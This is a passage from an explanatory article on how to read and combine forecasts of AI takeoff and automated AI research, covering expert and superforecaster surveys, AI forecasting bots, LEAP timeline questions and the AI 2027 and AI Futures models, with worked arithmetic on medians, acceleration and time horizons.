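| Highest says 99% instead | 8% | 30.0% | 20.6% |
| The two lowest drop out | 40% | 39.3% | 33.9% |

The median does not show that two forecasters take a takeoff seriously. Those two supply 110 of the 121 points that go into the mean, so the mean obscures the three who think a takeoff unlikely. The mean is still a reasonable choice if one camp is right and nobody knows which, because it treats each forecaster as equally likely to be right. The geometric mean looks like mild agreement around 11%, although only the forecaster at 8% gave an answer close to that. It is also very sensitive to tiny answers, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero.

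None of the methods for combining answers can make up for forecasters who drop out. If the two lowest forecasters leave, the median rises from 8% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. With a panel this divided, the organisers should publish all the answers, labelled by group.

The Good Judgment Project also "extremised" its pooled forecasts, pushing them away from 50%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that its best pooling methods beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, though better recruitment contributed too. Extremising makes sense when each person has a different piece of the evidence and is cautious because they lack the rest. Squaring the pooled odds in the example would turn 10.9% into 1.5%. That extra confidence isn't justified if the five have read the same evidence and disagree about what it means.

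Adding more people doesn't always improve forecasts either. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small, elite crowds outperformed larger ones in a multi-year forecasting contest. Takeoff panels have no comparable track record for identifying their best forecasters.

### AI systems on the panel

Since 2026, organisers have been able to add AI forecasters that roughly match skilled humans on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times reports that an AI forecast from the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars, while a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

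In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected to the July comparison, pointing out that the superforecasters' answers dated from 2024, when they worked mostly alone and did little updating. The company also asked whether the AI systems were mostly copying the market prices they had seen. *The Copier Line* found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten those prices.

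Metaculus has a more recent human baseline. Its Pro forecasters answer new questions each season, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that they could discuss the questions and that the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means the bots' probability for the actual outcome was 82% as high as the Pros', while a 0.26-point gap means it was 99.7% as high. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

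A takeoff panel needs conditional forecasts, and there is much less evidence about those. In 2026, FRI staff told Astral Codex Ten that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea. The staff thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were working on a new test.

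An AI system can answer many ordinary questions by reading the news and counting past cases faster than a person can. But there is no news about a world where AI systems already do nearly all AI research, so a forecaster asked whether progress there would be five times as fast has to work out what else would be true in that world. FRI staff said that AI forecasters told to adopt the view that advanced AI is coming soon raise their estimates on all AI questions without really working out the implications.

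Instructions can bias the answers too. Metaculus tells its in-house bots, in a standard prompt, that good forecasters lean towards things staying as they are, because change is usually slow. That is good advice for forecasting Tesla's deliveries next quarter, but on a question about fast takeoff it pushes the bots towards Ruth's answer.

Organisers also can't treat bots as independent experts, since many run on the same few models. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points, far more than the ten best did. Organisers should therefore report AI forecasts separately from the human median, along with the model and prompt used.

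## Asking directly whether automated research would speed up AI

Ruth and Omar disagree about what happens once AI systems can do AI research, so organisers can ask panellists to suppose they can and forecast what follows. METR and FRI did so with 18 people in a pilot study that METR published in August 2025. AI Impacts had asked several hundred AI researchers related questions in October 2023.

### Eighteen forecasts of a threefold acceleration

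METR and FRI recruited eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Each estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration in effective compute over some two-year period before 2029, then re-estimated it under several assumptions about what AI could do by 2027.

| Supposition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (median) | 8% (median) |
| AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% (median) | 18% (median) |
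| AI scores above human level on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

Both groups doubted that growth in physical computing power would speed up much. They thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the part of effective compute most likely to accelerate. This fits the feedback loop, which affects software before hardware.

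But if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software progress has to more than triple in speed for effective compute to grow three times as fast. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, fourfold from computing power and 2.5-fold from better software. Growing three times as fast would mean thousandfold growth a year. If computing power still grows fourfold, better software has to supply the remaining 250-fold, which is about six times its old pace (2.5⁶ is roughly 244). A forecaster could therefore expect automated research to make software progress four times as fast and still answer "no".

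When forecasters supposed that AI could succeed at month-long projects, the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' medians fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The gap narrowed because the superforecasters' median moved. The experts' median hardly changed, perhaps because they already expected AI to manage such projects, or because some raised their forecasts while others lowered them.

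Even on this supposition, both medians left about an 80% chance of no threefold acceleration before the 2029 deadline.

The result gives some support to using long projects as a warning sign. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar sign in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They say policymakers who assume that AGI is far off should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

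The forecasts changed little on the assumption of a high RE-Bench score because many participants already expected AI to reach top scores by 2027, and expected news can't change people's minds much. Suppose a superforecaster gives the acceleration an 8% chance and the high score a 90% chance. Even if the acceleration required the high score, learning that AI had reached it would raise the forecast only to 8% ÷ 0.9, or 8.9%.

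Participants also doubted that the test measured the right thing. One gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching the score, but expected developers to train their systems for a small, fixed set of tasks without giving them broader skills. Another thought the tasks did not capture novelty and open-ended planning, which might matter a lot for speeding up research.

Forecasters disagreed most when asked to suppose that a panel of experts had judged AI able to replace researchers. This assumes more than success on projects, because a company that can replace its researchers no longer has to wait for people to do the remaining steps. That may be why the expert forecasters thought acceleration more likely than not. A sceptical superforecaster might think the panel would be wrong about AI's abilities. Another might trust the panel but expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold progress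 back. Both would give a low probability of acceleration, so organisers should ask one question that supposes AI can replace researchers and another that supposes only that a panel says so.

### Why the groups still disagreed about society

The second half of the pilot covered four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For all four, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

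METR and FRI then asked participants to suppose that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. Both groups raised their forecasts significantly and by similar factors, but the gap remained. For example, if a superforecaster doubles an estimate from 0.4% to 0.8% and an expert doubles one from 20% to 40%, the gap between them grows from 19.6 to 39.2 percentage points.

In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether such an acceleration meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would bring such changes or disasters, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

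An invented example shows how much each disagreement could matter. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that an acceleration would mean AGI, and a 50% chance that AGI would double energy use in a year. Ignoring other causes, the expert's probability of a doubling, given an acceleration, is 45%. A superforecaster who puts those two chances at 50% and 1% arrives at 0.5%. Becoming certain that an acceleration means AGI would raise the superforecaster's forecast only to 1%, while accepting the expert's estimate of AGI's effect on energy use would raise it to 25%.

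In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI rose only to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. This also suggests that more evidence about research automation might do little to settle the dispute about AI's effects on society. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. METR wanted to investigate the source of the disagreement further before running a larger survey.

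### How much weight 18 people can bear

METR calls the results suggestive and warns that some of the summary figures are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. With eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers. If the experts answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the median would be 20%. Replacing the expert who answered 25% with one who answered 5% would lower the median to 12.5%.

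We can estimate the uncertainty by treating the eight experts as if they were a random draw from a larger population. Each would then have an even chance of being above or below that population's median. The median would lie outside the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest only if at most one of the eight answers fell on one side of it. The chance of that is 2 × (1 + 8) ÷ 2⁸, or about 7%. That range is therefore a 93% confidence interval for the median, and in the example it runs from 5% to 60%.

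However, METR and FRI did not choose the eight at random; they invited people with experience in either technical AI research or forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine-learning research. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends, and people who choose to do that may expect faster progress than the typical AI researcher does.

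The large gap over society is stronger evidence than the small differences over acceleration. One or two unusual recruits are unlikely to produce a 36-fold gap between medians on four separate events, whereas one changed answer could eliminate the difference between 20.5% and 18%. Neither result shows what AI experts in general believe.

### How researchers rated the intelligence explosion argument

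AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports answers from a far larger sample of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They made up 15% of those its emails could reach. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be more likely to accept. A journal published the results in October 2025, two years after the survey.

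Most respondents never saw a question about an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts wrote three such questions and gave each to a different random group of about 300 respondents. One group of 299 considered the argument that automated research and development could speed up technological progress more than tenfold, and chose a probability range for it being "broadly correct". The table compares their answers with those from the 2016 survey, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

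| Answer | 2016 (232 people) | 2023 (299 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In 2023, 53% of the group chose "about even chance" or higher for the argument being correct. That figure is a share of people, and the whole group's average probability could be much lower or higher. If 53 people out of 100 say 41% and the other 47 say 0%, the average is about 22%. If the 53 say 100% and the 47 say 40%, the average is about 72%.

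The full set of bands narrows this range. The average would be 34% if everyone in the 2023 survey meant the lowest number in their band, about 44% if everyone meant the middle, and 54% if everyone meant the highest. So 53% is close to the highest average the answers allow.

The result also depends on how the "about even" band is grouped. Only 29% of researchers clearly thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and 47% put it at 40% or less. The rest were in the "about even" band, which includes people at 41%, who think the argument more likely wrong than right. Adding this band to the 29% gives 53%, while adding it to the 47% gives 71% who think the argument no better than about even.

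Even the average of 44% is a rating of an argument about what a feedback loop "could" do. A caption in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* inaccurately describes a majority since 2016 as giving at least about an even chance that technological progress "becomes" more than ten times as fast within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. The argument respondents rated starts earlier, when AI does nearly all research and development, and it doesn't say that the speed-up will happen.

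The word "majority" is also doubtful. In 2016 the top three bands added up to 50% after rounding, so the median could have dropped to "unlikely" if a few people had answered differently. The 53% from 2023 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, before allowing for the people who didn't reply. Chance could easily have produced the three-point rise since 2016.

### Forecasts for 2 and 30 years after human-level AI

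The other two groups forecast events. AI Impacts asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. A group of 298 then estimated the chance that the rate of global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result. The median estimate was 20% within 2 years of such machines existing and 80% within 30 years.

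The last group, of 282 people, estimated the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions". Their medians were 10% within 2 years and 60% within 30. A system counted as vastly better if it was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that worked only as well as a person, but at a thousandth of the price, would therefore qualify, so even the 10% may overstate the chance of far superhuman ability.

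These medians have barely changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the same figures for 2016 and 2022, except that the last median was 50% in 2016. It concludes that the median participant did not, overall, expect a rapid acceleration from an intelligence explosion, but gave the idea substantial credence.

AI Impacts didn't ask about 5 or 10 years, though many people would still call a takeoff of that length fast. We can roughly estimate the 5-year figure by treating the first pair of medians as one person's forecast and assuming that the chance of no speed-up falls by the same proportion each year. It falls from 80% after 2 years to 20% after 30, or by about 4.8% a year, so the chance of a speed-up within 5 years is 1 − 0.80 × 0.952³, or about 31%. But the answers fit any figure between 20% and 80%, because a forecaster may expect most of the change to come early or late.

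The starting point is also late for a question about automated research. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that AI would be able to run a machine-learning study and write a conference-quality paper within 19 years, and an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 24 years. On those dates, AI might have been doing AI research for about five years before the starting point. If it had already made progress much faster by then, someone who firmly believed in the feedback loop could give a low chance of *another* tenfold increase.

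AI Impacts also collected evidence in the survey on why researchers might doubt the loop. It asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of several inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Automated research would increase those last two inputs first.

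This is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. More people than expected answered 0% or 100%, so AI Impacts suspects that some misunderstood the question. It is also hard to predict the effect of adding millions of AI researchers from the effect of halving the number of human ones.

### Has anyone asked again?

The answers from 2023 predate most of the evidence on automated research. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in July 2025 Katja Grace, the first author of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote that its results "should be out soon". She was replying to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* AI Impacts' blog posts up to the end of October 2025 include a reanalysis of the 2023 data and a page of answers about its methods, but no new results.

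In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large survey of experts. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, which RAND researchers then checked and revised.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's fourth LEAP round asked about indirect signs of the feedback loop. One was the capacity of very large data centres, which is relevant to the pilot's forecast that growth in physical computing power would not speed up much. The median expert expected this capacity to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, within the range of 62 to 108 that the International Energy Agency had already projected. Gigawatts measure electricity, and chips do more computation per gigawatt over time, but the forecast shows no sign of a surge beyond existing plans.

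In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly expected AI to go from assisting developers to developing AI on its own, and agreed that it could then improve itself repeatedly. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

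Twenty-five interviews can't provide percentages comparable to those from 2023. But if company and university researchers really differ, the results of a survey of conference authors depend partly on how much research companies choose to publish.

### Two different 20% forecasts

The pilot's experts and AI Impacts' respondents both gave 20%, but these forecasts don't confirm each other because the two groups were asked different questions. The experts were forecasting a threefold acceleration in AI's effective compute before 2029, whatever the cause. The respondents were forecasting something like a tenfold acceleration in all technology within two years of machines outperforming people at everything, whenever that happens. The same person could consistently answer 3% to the first question and 70% to the second.

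In the pilot, the same people answered all the questions and gave reasons, so METR could see which suppositions changed their minds. It could also see that many of the superforecasters who accepted a faster pace of AI progress still rejected its supposed effects on society. AI Impacts can't tell whether the people who accept the argument for an intelligence explosion also expect a rapid speed-up, because nobody answered both questions. But it assigned the questions at random, so the differences between its three groups come mainly from the questions rather than from who answered them.

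A better survey would combine these strengths. Each researcher would estimate the chance that AI systems will do nearly all AI research at some company by 2030, 2035 and 2045. They would then estimate how likely AI progress is to become three times as fast within two years of that milestone, and within five, and give a short reason. For a random half of the respondents, the two- and five-year periods could start at a different milestone, such as AI success on month-long projects.

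Such a survey needs about 385 answers to estimate within five percentage points what share of researchers hold a view. At AI Impacts' response rate of 15%, that means about 2,600 invitations. Comparing company researchers with academics at the same precision would take that many invitations to each group.

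## Finding what a timeline forecast assumes about automated research

Most surveys ask forecasters for a date but not how fast they expect research to move before then, so readers have to infer the expected acceleration by comparing the date with the panel's other answers. They can do this with the eighth round of LEAP, in which the same people forecast both the date of AGI and AI's progress over the next few years.

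The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that panellists made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

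The years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 80% puts it back:

| By | Experts' chance, if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall chance of AGI rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. A headline that gives 2050 as the year by which experts see a 50% chance of AGI is therefore about seven years too early. These figures are rough because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median year.

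### Twenty years between two forecasts

The same panel forecast when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The experts' median date for AGI is twenty years after their median date for these tasks.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) cites METR's finding that the 80% time horizon doubled about every 7.5 months from 2019 to 2025. If the horizon were eight hours in 2030 and kept doubling at that pace, it would double 32 times by 2050 and reach about 17 million working years, which is longer than any project. Someone who accepts both dates must expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that long software tasks are a poor guide to other work.

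The experts' answers about the near future imply that time horizons will grow more slowly. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Going from 3.4 hours to eight by the middle of 2030 takes only one doubling every 34 months. If that slower pace continued, AI would be completing tasks about half a working year long in 2050.

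So the medians are consistent if progress slows to about a fifth of its recent pace from 2027. Few panellists may believe that, since the medians can come from different people, and someone who picks 2030 may not have worked out the growth rate it implies.

A forecaster who expects automated research to speed up progress but still predicts AGI in 2050 must think AGI is much further away than a forecaster who predicts 2050 without any speedup. Suppose AGI is 20 years of ordinary progress away in 2030, and AI systems take over AI research in 2033 and triple its pace. Three years of progress happen before 2033, and the other 17 take less than six years, so AGI arrives in late 2038. For AGI to arrive in 2050 with the same speedup, it would have to be 3 + (17 × 3), or 54, years of ordinary progress away in 2030.

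The same sum works for any date. Take the years before AI takes over research, and add the years after it multiplied by the speed-up. For a forecast of AGI in 2050, the distance remaining in 2030 is:

| AI takes over research in | No speed-up | Twice as fast | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 20 years | 37 years | 54 years | 88 years |
| 2040 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 60 years |

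### Other reasons for a late date

Some of the twenty years may come from the wording of the question. LEAP's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. AI research is one such occupation, and so are diplomacy and psychotherapy. If AI did all AI research by 2035 but remained a mediocre diplomat, LEAP's AGI would not exist. (A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

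In the same round, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would rank with that of agriculture or the rise of humans. That is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. Some experts seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of LEAP's definition of AGI, which suggests that the definition matters.

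The correct answer also depends on when the panel recognizes that AI has met the definition. If AI met it in 2044 but most members weren't convinced until 2047, the correct answer would be 2047. The question does at least ask directly for the probability of a yes-or-no event, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommended after the first round asked for a share of votes.

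The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If the first capable system costs 100 times as much as a person and the cost halves every year, it will take more than four years to meet that limit. Meanwhile, an AI company might use the system for its own research, where a high price matters less.

The vote and the cost limit might each add a few years. For most of the twenty, a forecaster probably has to believe that skill at software will spread slowly to other work. Programs can automatically test code but not, for example, a negotiation. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, points out that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI can give a late date for AGI without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch sees this as a crucial difference between Eli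 Lifland, whose median was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. In Epoch's survey, though, people with later dates also tended to expect lower benchmark scores.

Even if AI spreads slowly, the question about automated research remains, because much of AI research is software work. A forecaster who expects AI to handle month-long software projects in the 2030s needs a reason to think those systems wouldn't help researchers teach AI the remaining jobs. There are good reasons, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, but readers can't tell from a date alone whether the forecaster has one.

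### How AI 2027 builds acceleration into its dates

The scenario AI 2027 came with two forecasts with stated assumptions. In one, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, defined as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, thirty times as fast. The definition also requires that the company be able to run thirty copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

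One of their methods extends METR's trend. It starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and doubles it every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median guess was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 1.5 working months. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take until December 2028.

But Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, because an AI that can plan a month's work may not find two months' work much harder. Ten doublings would then take 29 months and finish in August 2027, and even an unlimited number would take no more than 45 months. Their model separately adds any speedup from AI helping researchers.

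Their other method adds up the obstacles that remain once AI does very well on RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills, measuring them in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's median estimates total about 43 months, and those of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch total about 75. The FutureSearch forecasters expected AI to reach the necessary time horizon sooner than Lifland did, but they expected far more trouble with work that lacks ready-made tests (18 months against Lifland's 6) and with large codebases (11 against 3).

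The AI 2027 scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. After allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic's median for that milestone was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and that of three FutureSearch forecasters was 2033. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, the team's answer to whether things would really move that fast was "sort of no", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

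The forecast date depended partly on how much AI was assumed to speed up research. A programming error that overstated this speed-up made the model's median about nine months earlier. The speed-up was meant to rise gradually on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, research halfway there should have gone 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast.

The takeoff forecast begins where the timeline forecast ends. AI 2027's estimates for each step assume a fixed supply of computing power:

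| Milestone | Median date | Time people alone would need to reach the next one | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

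The speed-up is only fivefold, even though the forecast assumes that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. For the second step, 19 years of work would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and less than one month at 250 times. The model raises the speed-up gradually from 25 to 250, which gives a median of four months.

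The forecasters' human-only times add up to 118 years, which without any speed-up would put superintelligence in about 2145 instead of April 2028. Nearly all of the forecast's speed therefore comes from its assumptions about automated research, which rest largely on judgement. The forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. FutureSearch's forecasters gave the first step a median of 0.55 years, nearly twice AI 2027's median of 0.3.

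### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the same group replaced both forecasts with one model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the future into three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The model extends METR's trend, then adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that may get easier. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff.
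2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without people. Progress speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

The new model predicts less acceleration than the old one. With Lifland's median estimates, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In the old takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model, AI also has less effect on research before coding is fully automated. This change alone delayed the predicted date for a superhuman coder by about two years.

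Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2032. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of it, and 60% within three years. Another forecaster could give the same median date for the coder but expect superintelligence to take another thirty years.

The model is very sensitive to whether doublings get easier. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing this assumption alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa therefore built a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. It leaves out easier doublings and superhuman research taste, and rules out complete automation of research. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still late 2032.

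Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. An expert who forecasts AGI in 2050 can agree only if they expect such a stall or slowdown, or think AI could be superhuman at research for well over a decade without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

As of April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The newest update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moves both dates slightly earlier. It relies most on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow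 from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months.

The wait depends heavily on the starting uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting there would lengthen the wait to 44 months.

The new version also allows for the time it takes to retrain a model with better algorithms, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. LEAP's question has no such condition, so an expert who expects governments to restrict AI should give LEAP a later date. Some of the gap between the two forecasts may therefore come from expectations about politics.

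Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree about takeoff, although they use the same model and know each other's arguments well. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributes most of this disagreement to their different estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Replacing only Kokotajlo's estimate with Lifland's lengthens the forecast time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

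### Early dates from other groups

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AGI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and that the latest was 2045. To count as AGI, a system had to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents said the need for robots had made their dates later, by one to three years in one case. The median from LEAP's experts is 17 years later, even though their definition leaves out physical work.

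Part of the gap probably comes from who attended. A commenter on the survey noted that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. But other groups also give early dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of national-security professionals, the median best guess was 2032. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the boldest forecasts from AI developers at Anthropic and OpenAI are 2027 and 2028.

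An early date doesn't prove that the forecaster expects automated research to speed up AI progress, because calculations that leave out this feedback loop can also give early dates. In about 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted AGI in the late 2020s by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs and working out when computers would match it. Extrapolating the growth of AI companies' revenue also gives an early date. In late 2025, their revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually, which would bring it to $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

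### What to ask a forecaster who gives only a date

The most revealing follow-up is to ask for a second date: "When would AGI arrive if AI never gave researchers more help than it does now?" The difference between the two dates is the effect of the acceleration the forecaster expects. Suppose two more forecasters, Ines and Paul, join Ruth and Omar at the end of 2026:

| | Ruth | Omar | Ines | Paul |
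|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | 2033 | 2033 | 2050 | 2050 |
| When would it arrive without more help from AI? | 2033 | 2041 | 2050 | 2080 |
| When will AI do nearly all AI research? | 2033 | 2031 | 2035 | 2035 |
| How much faster will research then go? | No faster | 5 times | No faster | 3 times |

Paul's date is 17 years later than Ruth's, yet he expects a threefold acceleration and she expects none. A panel that collected only the first row would group Ruth with Omar and Paul with Ines. If it then learned that AI had taken over research at a company, it wouldn't know whose forecasts of later progress should change.

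Organisers should also ask Ines why she thinks research won't go any faster. If her reason is a shortage of computing power for experiments, she may change her mind when companies build more data centres. The new data centres may not affect her view much if she thinks new ideas are getting harder to find.

A few more questions separate a forecaster's views about research from their other views. The answer to "Which job will AI master last, and how much earlier would your date be without it?" shows how much the date depends on the definition. The answer to "Does your date allow for new laws, a war or a deliberate pause?" shows whether it is comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates. It also helps to ask about takeoff directly, with "How many years of ordinary progress do you expect in the year after AGI?", because a forecaster might expect research to speed up only after AGI arrives.

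## Checking forecasters' reasons against models of automated research

Ines expects AI systems to do nearly all AI research by 2035 without making it any faster, while Paul expects them to triple its pace. Ines might cite a shortage of computing power, and Paul a huge supply of new researchers. Economists have a standard equation for how factors like these affect the pace of research. Organisers can use it to check whether a forecaster's reason supports the forecast.

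### What researchers say in interviews

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how much of their work AI would automate within five years. All eight expected engineering, such as writing and debugging code, to be automated first, but they disagreed about how soon. Two expected AI to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments, which would automate at least half of their own work. Another called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. The researchers named several obstacles, including unreliability, shallow reasoning, poor open-ended planning and a lack of new ideas.

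Engineering has moved faster than most of the eight expected, and the debate is now mainly about planning and ideas. In one of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025, a company researcher argued that human time is a major constraint on progress and will stop being one once models can judge their own answers.

In sixteen of the interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limited computing power, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

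Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments for a slowdown fail. Academics had in mind decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, and one said that talk of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

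That risk may make academics more doubtful, and company researchers' stake in AI may make them less so. Some people didn't fit this divide, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the 25 through personal contacts or searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement". The counts therefore can't show how common each reason is among AI researchers in general.

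### Four pictures of automation

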